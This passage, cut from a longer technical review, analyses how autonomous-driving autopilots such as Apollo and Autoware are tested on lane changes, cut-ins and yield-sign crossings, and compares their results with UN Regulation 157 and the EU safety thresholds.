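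| LGSVL | 65.6 / 1.3 | 35.6 / 2.5 | 25.6 / 3.8 | 20.6 / 5.0 |

A slower ego vehicle needs a larger gap behind it because it takes longer to move over, which gives the arriving vehicle more time to close in. At the yield sign, the critical x_a increased with speed because those tests placed a faster ego vehicle further from the merge point. Here the distance to the merge point is the same at every speed.

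The exact figures depend on the fixed 13.5 m. If a lane change took 3 seconds at any speed, the critical x_a for Apollo would always be about 126 m. A slow car would still need more room if the tester measured the gap from the car itself, about 111 m at 5 m/s compared with 81 m at 15 m/s.

As in the merge, the rear condition is stricter than necessary. If the outer lane is clear, the arriving vehicle only has to slow to the ego vehicle's speed. With Apollo's braking rules, the critical x_a would then be roughly 97 m at 5 m/s, 51 m at 10 m/s and 29 m at 15 m/s, each plus a car length.

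None of the conditions requires the ego vehicle to leave its lane before it reaches the stopped vehicle. At 5 m/s, Apollo can stop within 6.1 m but needs 13.5 m to move over, so if the stopped vehicle is 8 m ahead, Apollo can brake in time but cannot steer around it. The practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues rated the method highly valuable and gave a similar example, in which emergency braking may avoid a collision where other actions would not. They expected differences in performance to be clearest in such cases.

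### Apollo: software failures, blocked lanes and rear collisions

The sweep covered ego speeds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s and otherwise followed the procedure for the merge.

At 5 m/s, about half of Apollo's runs ended in a software failure while the ego vehicle was changing lane, mainly because the autopilot could not find a feasible way to continue. Apollo reliably changed lane only when the arriving vehicle was at least 135 m behind the merge point and the front vehicle at least 165 m beyond it, whereas the model requires only 119.6 m and 6.1 m, respectively. Oddly, when the arriving vehicle was at 160 m or more, Apollo also succeeded with the front vehicle at 35 m, although it failed with the front vehicle at 30 m and at 40 m.

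At 10 m/s, Apollo waited whenever the arriving vehicle was 55 m away or less. At 60 m, it moved out in 18 of 26 runs, and the arriving vehicle hit it in 15 of those 18. At 65 m, it changed lane safely as long as the front vehicle was at least 40 m away. The critical value is 89.6 m, so waiting was the safe choice at 60 m. By the rough calculation above, an arriving vehicle that only has to slow down needs 51 m plus a car's length, so 60 m leaves about 4 m to spare, which a braking delay of a third of a second would use up.

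The verdicts at this speed also did not improve steadily as the arriving vehicle's distance increased. With the front vehicle at 60 m, Apollo changed lane safely when the arriving vehicle was at 60 to 70 m, had software failures at 75 and 80 m, waited at 85 to 95 m, and changed lane safely again from 100 m.

At higher speeds, Apollo needed far more room than the model requires. At 15 m/s, it changed lane safely only when the front vehicle was at least 190 m away and the arriving vehicle at least 180 m away. At 20 m/s, these distances were 210 m and 190 m. When the front vehicle was closer, Apollo often began to move over and then stopped, blocking the outer lane. At 15 m/s, it did this even when the arriving vehicle was 320 m away and the front vehicle was 160 m away, five times the critical distance.

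### Autoware, Carla and LGSVL

Autoware stayed in its lane in all 381 runs. Li and colleagues traced this to two rules in its software. While the car is moving, Autoware steers at such a small angle that it would hit the stopped vehicle even from 54.3 m away. It would steer more sharply if it first slowed to a standstill, but then its rule for the gap behind gets in the way. This rule requires a distance of

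3v_a + v_a²/2 − v_e²/2

where v_a is the speed of the arriving vehicle. The formula amounts to three seconds at full speed followed by braking at only 1 m/s², although Autoware itself can brake at 5 m/s². For a stationary ego vehicle and an arriving vehicle at 80 km/h, it gives 313 m. The largest distance in the sweep was 320 m, and the arriving vehicle covers the extra 7 m in a third of a second, while the ego vehicle is still braking.

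Carla's autopilot crashed at 5 m/s with the arriving vehicle 18 to 31 m behind the merge point, and at 10 m/s with it 13 to 29 m behind. These distances are far below the critical values of 91.6 m and 61.6 m. The commentary by Li and colleagues instead compares the crashes with 31.5 m and 37.1 m, which are the critical values for the yield-sign merge. The ego vehicle starts 13.5 m before the merge point, so in the closest crash it steered into a car right beside it. At 15 and 20 m/s, Carla's autopilot never changed lane.

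LGSVL's tests again assume unrealistic brakes. At 5 m/s, its autopilot stayed in its lane when the arriving vehicle was within 10 m of the merge point, which was clearly right because that vehicle was then beside the ego vehicle or just ahead of it.

### Safety failures and lost performance

Apollo's and Carla's collisions are safety failures, and under the model the ego vehicle could have avoided them by waiting. In Apollo's collisions, the arriving vehicle struck the ego vehicle, but the ego vehicle was required to give way, as in the merge.

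Apollo's blocked lanes and software failures also count as safety problems, even though these runs did not end in a collision. A car that stops halfway into a lane with traffic at 80 km/h depends on other drivers to brake in time. A software failure during a lane change is dangerous for the same reason, since it may leave the car between two lanes without a plan.

Autoware lost performance by refusing to change lane, as did Carla at 15 and 20 m/s. Apollo also lost performance at 20 m/s, because it waited when the arriving vehicle was 160 m away, more than twice the critical distance. Autoware would rank first on collisions alone, even though it never got past the stopped vehicle.

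### A rear vehicle with adjustable aggressiveness

*Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2026) uses a scripted vehicle that comes up from behind in the target lane and tries to keep the ego vehicle out. A single number, the aggressiveness α, sets how hard it tries.

They model the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a move and the follower sees it and picks the best reply. The leader should therefore choose its move with that reply in mind. *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which uses the game to make the ego vehicle's decisions, includes an example. If the ego vehicle changes lane and the other vehicle accelerates, the costs are 1 for the ego vehicle and 6 for the other. If the other vehicle takes its other option, the costs are 3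 and 4. That option has the lower cost for the other vehicle, so the ego vehicle should expect a cost of 3 from changing lane and compare it with the cost of staying in its lane.

In Wang and colleagues' version, the ego vehicle is the leader and chooses an acceleration and whether to change lane. The rear vehicle is the follower and chooses an acceleration from a fixed list. At each time step, the rear vehicle predicts where each option would put it one step later and chooses the option with the highest payoff. It receives a reward for holding the ego vehicle off and for staying at an effective distance and a similar speed. It receives a large penalty for a collision, whatever the value of α.

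The parameter α runs from 0 to 50. In the general payoff formula, a rear vehicle that has blocked the ego vehicle for T time steps earns R·T·α/50, where R is a constant. If the ego vehicle gets in, the rear vehicle loses 2R·(1 − α/50). Leaving aside the other terms, the difference between blocking and giving way after 10 steps is 2R at α = 0 and 10R at α = 50, so this formula rewards blocking even at α = 0.

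Wang and colleagues tested two more specific definitions of the blocking reward. In the first, α shifts the weight from a comfortable ride to obstruction, so a higher value produces harder acceleration. In the second, α sets how early the blocking starts. The rear vehicle begins to match the ego vehicle's speed once the gap falls below a base distance plus α metres. In their example, the base distance is 20 m and this range grows from 20 to 70 m as α increases.

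All the reported simulations started from the same traffic situation. The ego vehicle and the rear vehicle both drove at 30 km/h, with the rear vehicle 10 m behind in the target lane. A third vehicle drove 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle at 25 km/h, and a fourth drove 20 m ahead of the rear vehicle at 35 km/h. Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of 11 values of α for each definition, 2,200 in total. As α increased, the ego vehicle completed fewer lane changes, and the successful ones took longer.

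The result supports the claim that α controls difficulty, but only for this one starting situation and a simulated ego vehicle that avoids risk. It is unclear why the second definition worked. The rear vehicle started 10 m away, already inside the 20 m range that applies at α = 0, so extending the range could not have had an effect at the start. The effect may have come from the penalty for driving at a different speed from the ego vehicle, which also grows with α in this definition.

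In each failure, the ego vehicle judged the lane change unsafe and waited until time ran out, without a collision. Waiting was correct if the rear vehicle had left no safe gap, and otherwise it was at most a loss of performance. Wang and colleagues do not calculate whether a safe lane change was still possible. By the rear condition from the sweep, with Apollo's brakes and a 13.5 m move, the starting gap is about 3 m too short even if the rear vehicle holds its speed.

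In their July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues object to scripted vehicles that react to the ego vehicle. They argue that making such a vehicle obstructive while still leaving the ego vehicle a safe response is as complex as designing a safe autopilot. They prefer conflicts in which the ego vehicle has to give way, because the tester can then fix the other vehicles' behaviour in advance. Their objection is a good reason not to treat a low success rate at α = 50 as a defect. α is more useful for comparing two autopilots against the same opponent, or for finding the level at which one of them starts making mistakes rather than just waiting.

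### Steering, speeding and gaps in dense traffic

Neither method models steering in any detail. In the game, the ego vehicle is either in one lane or the other. In the sweep, it always needs 13.5 m to change lane, which becomes unrealistic at higher speeds. A car that moves sideways by a distance w in a time t, and is moving straight ahead again at the end, needs a sideways acceleration of at least 4w/t². For a lane 3.5 m wide, that is 1.9 m/s² at 5 m/s, 7.7 m/s² at 10 m/s and 17 m/s² at 15 m/s. The last figure is well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The requirement is lower if the 13.5 m only brings the car to the lane marking, but the car then still has to straighten up.

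This weakens the claim that Carla's autopilot is too cautious at 15 and 20 m/s. If the stopped vehicle is just beyond the stopping distance, a real car at these speeds might not have room to steer around it. The autopilot's failure to change lane would be hard to justify if the stopped vehicle were far ahead, because the car could then spread the lane change over a longer distance.

As in the merge, an arriving vehicle that accelerates is a problem for the sweep only if it exceeds the speed limit. At 100 km/h, the critical x_a for Apollo at 10 m/s would rise from 90 to about 125 m. The game, by contrast, includes a rear vehicle that speeds up to close the gap.

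Dense traffic is harder for both. At 10 m/s, Apollo's critical values add up to a space of 107 m between the arriving vehicle and the front vehicle, or 4.8 seconds at the speed limit. If cars follow each other at two-second intervals, such a space never opens. Human drivers get out because someone lets them in, but a car that waited for the full space would stay behind the stopped vehicle until the traffic thinned out.

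Testing that kind of negotiation requires several vehicles that react to each other. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) describes a way to extend the Stackelberg game to three drivers by treating it as two successive two-driver games. Wang and colleagues leave tests with several interacting vehicles to future work.

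## Another car cuts in: the boundary drawn by UN Regulation No. 157

The ego vehicle decides whether to enter another car's path in the merge and the lane change, but in a cut-in the other driver decides and the ego vehicle can only respond. Some cut-ins leave it no time to respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) therefore defines which cut-in crashes an automated car must avoid.

The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to UN treaty records. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The current version, the 01 series of amendments, took effect in January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks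 changes to the regulation, lists four later supplements adopted by June 2025. None of its summaries mentions a change to the cut-in rule.

The general requirement is that the system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. For cut-ins, the regulation defines "preventable" numerically.

### The condition for a cut-in

Two cars drive in neighbouring lanes, with the ego vehicle behind and faster. The other car then moves into the ego vehicle's lane. Four parameters largely determine how dangerous this is: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between the ego vehicle's front and the other car's rear, and the other car's sideways speed.

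The regulation measures the time to collision when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The ego vehicle must avoid a crash if, at that moment,

time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the speed difference. Multiplying both sides by v_rel turns this into a gap:

gap > v_rel² / 12 + 0.35 × v_rel

The first term is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² down to the other car's speed. The second term allows 0.35 seconds for reacting and building up the braking. If the ego vehicle is 5 m/s faster, the threshold is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. If it is 10 m/s faster, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m, about three times as long.

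The condition applies only if the other car keeps its forward speed after the cut-in, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measuring point. A car that starts with its wheels 0.8 m from the lane marking has to move 1.1 m to reach the measuring point, so the condition covers sideways speeds up to about 1.5 m/s. If the car starts only 0.2 m from the marking, the limit drops to about 0.7 m/s.

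### The careful-driver model

An annex to the regulation contains two models of a human driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. A tester simulates the cut-in with one of these models controlling the ego vehicle. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable.

The first model represents a competent and careful driver, who responds only by braking:

1. Perception begins when the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
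2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the movement as a cut-in. It counts as dangerous only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². Once the other car is fully in front, the limit rises to 0.85 g.

With a speed difference of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before braking starts, by about 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and by about 4 m more before the speeds match. The driver therefore avoids the crash only if the gap is at least 21 m when perception begins.

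The 2-second threshold seems to cause crashes at high speed differences. Suppose the driver's 0.75-second delay starts only when the time to collision has fallen to 2 seconds, so that braking begins 1.25 seconds before impact. At a speed difference of 20 m/s, 25 m of the gap are left by then, but the driver needs about 30 m even with the harder braking. On this reading, the modelled driver crashes no matter how far ahead the other car cuts in. The problem begins at a speed difference of roughly 55 km/h. Under the original 60 km/h limit, that would have required the car cutting in to be almost stationary, and the regulation's charts for this model stop at 60 km/h. Such speed differences are much more plausible at 130 km/h.

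### The fuzzy safety model

*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the second model as braking gently early to avoid braking hard later. The model is called fuzzy because it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of giving a yes or no.

It starts with a sideways check. The other car must be ahead, slower, and moving towards the ego vehicle's lane. It must also be on course to get there before the ego vehicle has driven past:

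sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + both car lengths) / v_rel + 0.1 s

If a car drifts over so slowly that the ego vehicle will already have passed it, the model does not brake.

The model then makes two distance checks. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and the other car at 10 m/s. The proactive check assumes that the other car might brake to a stop at 7 m/s². The ego vehicle reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at either a comfortable 4 m/s² or a maximum of 6 m/s². The resulting distances are

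- safe: 20 × 0.75 + 20²/(2 × 4) − 10²/(2 × 7) + 2 = 59.9 m
- unsafe: 20 × 0.75 + 20²/(2 × 6) − 10²/(2 × 7) = 41.2 m

The 2 m is the space that should remain when both cars have stopped. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the formula for the danger rating subtracts these 2 m from the gap a second time. The rating therefore rises from 0 at a gap of 61.9 m to 1 at 43.2 m. The model brakes at the rating multiplied by 4 m/s², which is about 2.5 m/s² at a gap of 50 m. The careful driver would not yet see any danger at that gap, because the time to collision is 5 seconds.

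The critical check assumes that the other car keeps its speed. If the ego vehicle is not yet braking, the safe distance is 20 m and the unsafe distance is 15.8 m. As the gap shrinks from the safe to the unsafe distance, the braking rises from 4 to 6 m/s². Whichever check triggers it, the braking starts 0.75 seconds later and builds up at 12.65 m/s² per second, the same rate as in the careful-driver model.

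### From a driver model to a map

A tester turns a driver model into a chart by running a parameter sweep with the model in place of the autopilot and marking the collision as preventable or unpreventable for each combination of speed, gap and sideways speed. The regulation contains such charts for ego speeds of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h. The autopilot has to match the boundary between the preventable and unpreventable areas.

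The table gives a small part of such a map. The values are for lanes 3.5 m wide and cars 1.9 m wide, with the other car starting from the centre of its lane and moving sideways at a constant speed. Each entry is the smallest gap, in metres, at which the crash is preventable. This is the gap there would be when the other car's wheel is 0.3 m past the marking if the ego vehicle had not yet braked.

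| Speed difference | Sideways speed | UN condition | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 11.8 | 16.1 |

The UN condition is stricter than the careful driver model for fast cut-ins and more lenient for slow ones, because it doesn't depend on sideways speed as long as the movement is visible for 0.72 seconds. The driver model's result depends heavily on that speed, since only a slow cut-in gives the driver time to start braking before the other car's wheel reaches the measuring point.

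### Where the models disagree

The fuzzy model shifts the boundary again. It has no 0.375 m threshold and no 0.4-second recognition time, so it can react as soon as the other car starts to move over. With a speed difference of 10 m/s and a sideways speed of 1 m/s, it needs a gap of about 19 m at that moment. The careful driver brakes harder but needs almost 25 m.

If the gap is 24 m when the other car starts to move, the careful-driver model crashes and the fuzzy model does not. The UN condition requires the ego vehicle to avoid a crash at this gap. At 22 m, the models' results are the same, but the UN condition no longer applies. If an autopilot crashed at 22 m, the crash would therefore count as unavoidable under the careful-driver model but avoidable under the fuzzy model.

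The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, compared driver models of this kind for motorway driving in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The comparison matters for approval because the regulation lets testers use either model as guidance and does not rank them. The Centre also publishes software for the fuzzy model, so testers can compute the full maps.

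The boundary also depends on how the tester describes the cut-in. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the choice of parameters affects the assessment, and that the size of the effect depends on the scenario type, driver model and test criteria. The table above, for example, assumes that the car cutting in reaches its sideways speed at once. Real cars take time to do so, and this slower start would give the fuzzy model and the careful driver different amounts of warning.

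A two-colour map also doesn't show how often each cut-in happens. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes ways to quantify the regulation's two criteria, foreseeability and preventability, with cut-ins as one of three examples. For preventability, it uses simulations to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver could not avoid the crash. A probability is more informative than two categories near the boundary, where a small change in reaction time changes whether a crash is classed as preventable. But the estimate still depends on the driver model, and the paper does not establish whether its own model is appropriate.

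### Does a human yardstick excuse too much?

Regulators who judge an automated car by what a human driver could do may excuse crashes that the car could have avoided, because a computer doesn't need the 0.4 seconds a human takes to recognise a cut-in or the 0.75 seconds to move a foot to the brake. Both driver models also respond only by braking, so a crash that the car could have avoided by steering into an empty lane can count as unpreventable.

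The UN condition partly answers this objection, because it allows only 0.35 seconds before full braking. But it exempts some avoidable crashes. Suppose the speed difference is 10 m/s and the gap is 11 m when the wheel is 0.3 m past the marking. The condition does not apply, because it starts at 11.8 m. Yet a car that braked at 8 m/s² after a 0.25-second delay would need only 8.75 m to avoid the crash.

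According to the regulation's annex, an automated system may be able to prevent some of the crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. Under the general requirements, the system must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another one. In principle, this covers the crash at 11 m, but the requirement contains no number that a tester could check a result against.

The human yardstick has the advantage of making the pass mark explicit. Anyone can calculate before the test whether the car must avoid a crash in a given cut-in, and a manufacturer cannot redefine "unavoidable" after a crash. A boundary based on the car's own braking limits, like the one for the merge, would excuse fewer crashes, but the pass mark would vary from car to car and be more lenient for cars with weak brakes. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated* (2025) notes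 that the word "preventable" implies that some risk will remain.

The boundary works best as a minimum standard. A crash on the preventable side is strong evidence against the autopilot, because a human with slower reactions would have avoided it. Calling a crash on the other side unavoidable requires a second calculation that uses the car's own limits.

### Merges and intersections: the EU rules

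UN Regulation No. 157 has no rules for intersections because the roads it covers have none. Its lane-change rules work like the rear condition in the lane-change tests. If the traffic makes it necessary, the ego vehicle may force an approaching car to brake, but at no more than 3 m/s². The calculation assumes that this car starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the ego vehicle begins to cross the marking, or 1.4 seconds if the ego vehicle was not clearly visible beforehand. The gap must never shrink below the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second.

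For an ego vehicle at 10 m/s and an approaching car at 80 km/h, this requires a gap of about 40 m, or 52 m with the longer delay. In their lane-change tests, Li and colleagues required 59.5 m at the same point for Apollo, because they assumed the approaching car has to stop completely. Unlike those tests, the UN rule also takes speeding into account. If the sensors detect no car behind, the system must assume one is just out of range and driving 30 km/h above the limit, up to 160 km/h.

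*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles in a fixed area, and includes junctions. It adopts the UN parameters for lane changes and for joining a motorway. When the vehicle turns into a road with priority traffic, that traffic should not have to slow down. If it does, the time to collision must stay above a threshold based on a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s². The same two values apply to crossing a priority road and to turning across oncoming traffic.

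A driver on the priority road who reacts and brakes in this way at 50 km/h needs 53 m to stop, the distance the car would cover in 3.8 seconds at its initial speed. For a merge, the driver only has to slow down to the ego vehicle's speed. In the yield-sign merge with Apollo starting at 10 m/s, the arriving vehicle would have to start about 69 m from the merge point under the EU values if the road ahead is clear, compared with 95 m in the tests by Li and colleagues. The European boundary therefore permits some merges that their method rules out.

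The EU rules have their own cut-in condition, which for most vehicles is 0.1 seconds stricter than the UN one. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid the crash if the time to collision is at least 1.64 seconds, rather than 1.74. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the threshold is 3.63 seconds, because it is based on braking at only 2.4 m/s² to keep the passengers from falling. At this speed difference, a shuttle with standing passengers has to avoid the crash only if the gap is more than about 60 m, compared with 27 m for other vehicles.

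Besides testing against these thresholds, manufacturers must generate scenarios for other foreseeable critical situations and document their method. They may use parameters other than those listed if they can justify them with data from vehicles in service. Under the rules, the values should not be limited to those already seen in recorded traffic, which supports computing or searching for test cases instead of only replaying recordings.

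*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year under the EU's small-series scheme. The amendment makes unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated valet parking. It also adds a yielding test for car parks, in which another vehicle reaches a junction or merging area at about the same time as the ego vehicle. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. For junctions on public roads, the amendment replaced a drawing but did not change the thresholds.

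### The new UN regulation for automated driving in general

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). They are not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that they have six months to object to the UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

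The new regulation takes a different approach from Regulation No. 157. Its central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group explaining in March that the regulation relies less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road.

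Manufacturers therefore largely define for themselves what a competent and careful driver would do at a merge or an intersection. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this standard. They could use a reference driver model or compare specific behaviours.

This loses some of the clarity that was the best argument for the human benchmark. Two testing laboratories can calculate the same threshold for the same cut-in under Regulation No. 157, whereas two manufacturers could defend different boundaries for the same merge under the new regulation, and the approval authority would have to judge both arguments. But a fixed formula covers only the situations its drafters thought of, and the cut-in condition doesn't cover a car that brakes after moving over.

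A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they have approval under the new regulation. A manufacturer could then choose between meeting a fixed cut-in threshold and making its own safety argument.

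## Crossing an intersection protected by a yield sign

At a crossing, the ego vehicle drives across the priority road instead of joining it. The two cars do not end up in the same lane, so the arriving vehicle can keep its speed if the ego vehicle gets out of its way in time. But the ego vehicle has further to go, because it must clear the whole critical zone and not just reach a merge point. In their 2024 tests, Li and colleagues set the length of this zone, cd, to 24 m and the speed limit on the priority road again to 80 km/h.

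### How much room a crossing needs

Here, x_a is now the distance from the arriving vehicle to the edge of the critical zone, and x_f is the distance from the far end of the zone to the front vehicle. As in the merge, waiting is safe if B(v_e) ≤ x_e.

To go first, the ego vehicle has to cover x_e + cd. At full acceleration this takes the time AT(v_e, x_e + cd), during which an arriving vehicle at the speed limit covers vl·AT(v_e, x_e + cd). The arriving vehicle must not reach the zone before the ego vehicle has left it, so

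vl·AT(v_e, x_e + cd) ≤ x_a

The ego vehicle leaves the zone at speed AV(v_e, x_e + cd) and must be able to stop behind the front vehicle:

B(AV(v_e, x_e + cd)) ≤ x_f

Apollo starts from a standstill at the edge of the zone and has to cover 24 m. Its published table lists 5.0 seconds for 20 m and 6.0 seconds for 30 m, so 24 m takes about 5.4 seconds. In that time the arriving vehicle covers 120 m. Apollo leaves the zone at about 9.2 m/s and needs about 15.6 m to stop. Li and colleagues give critical values of 120.0 m and 15.4 m for these two distances.

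Apollo starts 17.3 m before the zone at 10 m/s and has to travel 41.3 m to clear it. This takes about 3.3 seconds, during which the arriving vehicle travels 73 m. Apollo leaves the zone at about 15.2 m/s and needs about 32 m to stop. The published values are 73.9 m for the arriving vehicle's distance and 32.2 m for Apollo's stopping distance.

The table compares Apollo's critical values for the merge and the crossing, in metres, with x_a before the slash and x_f after it.

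| | From standstill | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 59.5 / 0 | 84.1 / 7.6 | 95.1 / 21.8 | 103.3 / 40.1 |
| Crossing | 120.0 / 15.4 | 84.8 / 20.2 | 73.9 / 32.2 | 71.5 / 49.8 |

The merge condition includes the 59.5 m that the arriving vehicle needs to stop, which it would cover in 2.7 seconds at the speed limit. The crossing condition instead includes the distance the arriving vehicle travels while the ego vehicle drives through the zone. A crossing therefore needs a smaller gap than a merge only if the ego vehicle gets through the zone in less than 2.7 seconds. Apollo takes 1.7 seconds if it starts at 10 m/s but 5.4 seconds from a standstill, so it needs a larger gap to cross than to merge if it has already stopped for traffic.

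If the arriving vehicle breaks the speed limit, the critical x_a grows in proportion to its speed. At 100 km/h, it would be 150 m instead of 120 m for an ego vehicle starting from a standstill. The condition contains no safety margin, since it allows the arriving vehicle to enter the zone just as the ego vehicle leaves. But the two cars' paths overlap in only part of the 24 m, so there would still be some gap between the cars.

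### Why a run without a collision can fail

For crossings, the oracle checks two rules at every step of the simulation, in addition to looking for collisions:

- Two vehicles must never be in the critical zone at the same time.
- The ego vehicle must never stop inside the critical zone.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives halfway into the intersection, detects the arriving vehicle and stops, and the other vehicle gets past. The run breaks both rules even though there is no collision. The ego vehicle yielded in the intersection instead of before it, and it avoided a crash only because the other vehicle had room to pass or time to brake.

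The rule against sharing the zone is stricter than safety requires. Two cars can be in a 24 m zone at once and still be several metres apart, with a comfortable post-encroachment time measured where their paths overlap. The rule is even stricter in tests from a standstill, because the car starts at the edge of the zone and breaks the rule if it rolls forward a metre while another car passes. Breaking only this rule is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a collision or a stop in the middle of the intersection.

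### Where the four autopilots fail

Of the 3,622 runs, 1,819 (50%) failed, including 221 (6%) with collisions. The collision rate was lower than the 17% in the merge tests, which counted only collisions as failures. The ego vehicle again started at its stopping distance and could have waited outside the zone, so all of the crossing failures were avoidable under the model.

The table shows the distances of the arriving vehicle, in metres, at which the autopilots failed when the front vehicle was at least 80 m beyond the zone. The critical x_a is in brackets. The two approximate critical values follow from the formula.

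| Autopilot | From standstill | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 120–245 (120.0) | 120–230 (84.8) | 160–320 (73.9) | 160–320 (71.5) |
| Autoware | 40–215 (165.0) | 40–125 (95.6) | 40–100 (76.5) | between 40 and 95 (about 74) |
| Carla | 0–20 (72.2) | 0–20 (55.6) | 0–40 (about 50) | 0–40 (48.9) |
| LGSVL | 0–50 (39.7) | 0–45 (37.2) | 0–45 (34.9) | 0–45 (32.6) |

Apollo failed 500 of its 903 runs without a collision. It waited correctly when the arriving vehicle was close, but when that vehicle was further away, Apollo drove into the zone and then stopped or crept along until the other car had passed. Apollo probably set off because the road looked clear and then reversed its decision. At 10 m/s with the arriving vehicle 160 m away, it had more than twice the room it needed to go first and could also have stayed out of the zone, but it did neither. At 15 m/s, it never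 went first, even when the arriving vehicle was 320 m away and would need 14 seconds to reach the zone, which Apollo needed just over 3 seconds to clear.

Autoware broke the rules in the same way. Starting from a standstill, it waited correctly only when the arriving vehicle was already at the edge of the zone. It also had eight collisions, all at 10 or 15 m/s. In each, it began to cross, accelerated, then braked and stopped where the two routes meet, and the arriving vehicle hit it. The front vehicle was always closer than the critical x_f, so Autoware should have waited before the zone. It apparently reacted to the lack of room on the far side only after entering.

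Carla's autopilot moved into gaps that were far too short. From a standstill, it collided when the arriving vehicle was between 16.9 and 18.8 m away. At 40 m it crossed without a collision, although the critical value is 72.2 m. The arriving vehicle must have slowed down, because at the speed limit it would have reached the zone after 1.8 seconds, and the autopilot takes more than 3 seconds to clear it. The autopilot did handle one situation well, never entering the zone when the front vehicle stood right at its exit.

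LGSVL's autopilot did not wait safely in any of its 960 runs. Whenever it gave way, it was already inside the zone. It also collided 129 times, all in runs where the arriving vehicle was slightly beyond the critical distance. Full acceleration would have taken the car across in time, but only because this simulated car can reach 16.6 m/s within 1.1 seconds.

### What the sweep located and what it left open

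The collision counts overstate the number of separate defects found. Carla's 84 collisions come from seven combinations of starting speed and arriving distance. Each combination appears 12 times because the sweep repeated it with 12 positions of the front vehicle, and the position did not affect the outcome.

Interval refinement also located some edges of the failing ranges much more precisely than others. The upper edge of Apollo's failing range from a standstill is known to within 5 m because it lies close to the change from caution to progress. The lower edge lies somewhere between 80 m, where Apollo waited correctly, and 120 m, where it broke a rule. Both verdicts count as caution, so the procedure added no tests in between. Refining every change of verdict would locate such edges more precisely but require more runs.

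Random tests would find some of these defects easily. Apollo's failing range from a standstill covers at least 39% of the tested distances, so five random runs would have about a 92% chance of hitting it once a tester had set up the crossing. LGSVL's collisions at 10 m/s would be much harder to find. They occurred only at 42.5 m, between collision-free runs at 41.9 and 43.1 m, so random tests at this speed would hit the failing range at most about once in 270 runs.

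### Adding vehicles that rule out the current plan

All of these tests had one arriving vehicle, but a busy intersection has several. *Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Karimi and Duggirala, 2022) starts with a test case that has a safe solution and adds vehicles to make it harder.

An ego behaviour is a solution to a test case if it reaches the destination without colliding or breaking a traffic rule. One test case is more complex than another if its solutions are a proper subset of the other's, so every solution to the harder case also solves the easier one, but some solutions to the easier case fail in the harder one. This criticality order ranks test cases by which responses remain safe.

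A program cannot compare the two sets of solutions directly, because both are infinite. Karimi and Duggirala therefore leave the existing vehicles' movements unchanged and only add new vehicles. Any ego behaviour that hit or cut off an existing vehicle still does, so the set of solutions cannot grow. This argument fails if a new vehicle makes a traffic rule inapplicable, as an ambulance may do with a no-stopping sign, and the method leaves such cases out.

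The program produces two example drives, called certificates, to show that the set has shrunk without becoming empty. The complexity certificate solves the old test case but fails to give way to one of the new vehicles. The solvability certificate solves the new test case.

The algorithm works as follows:

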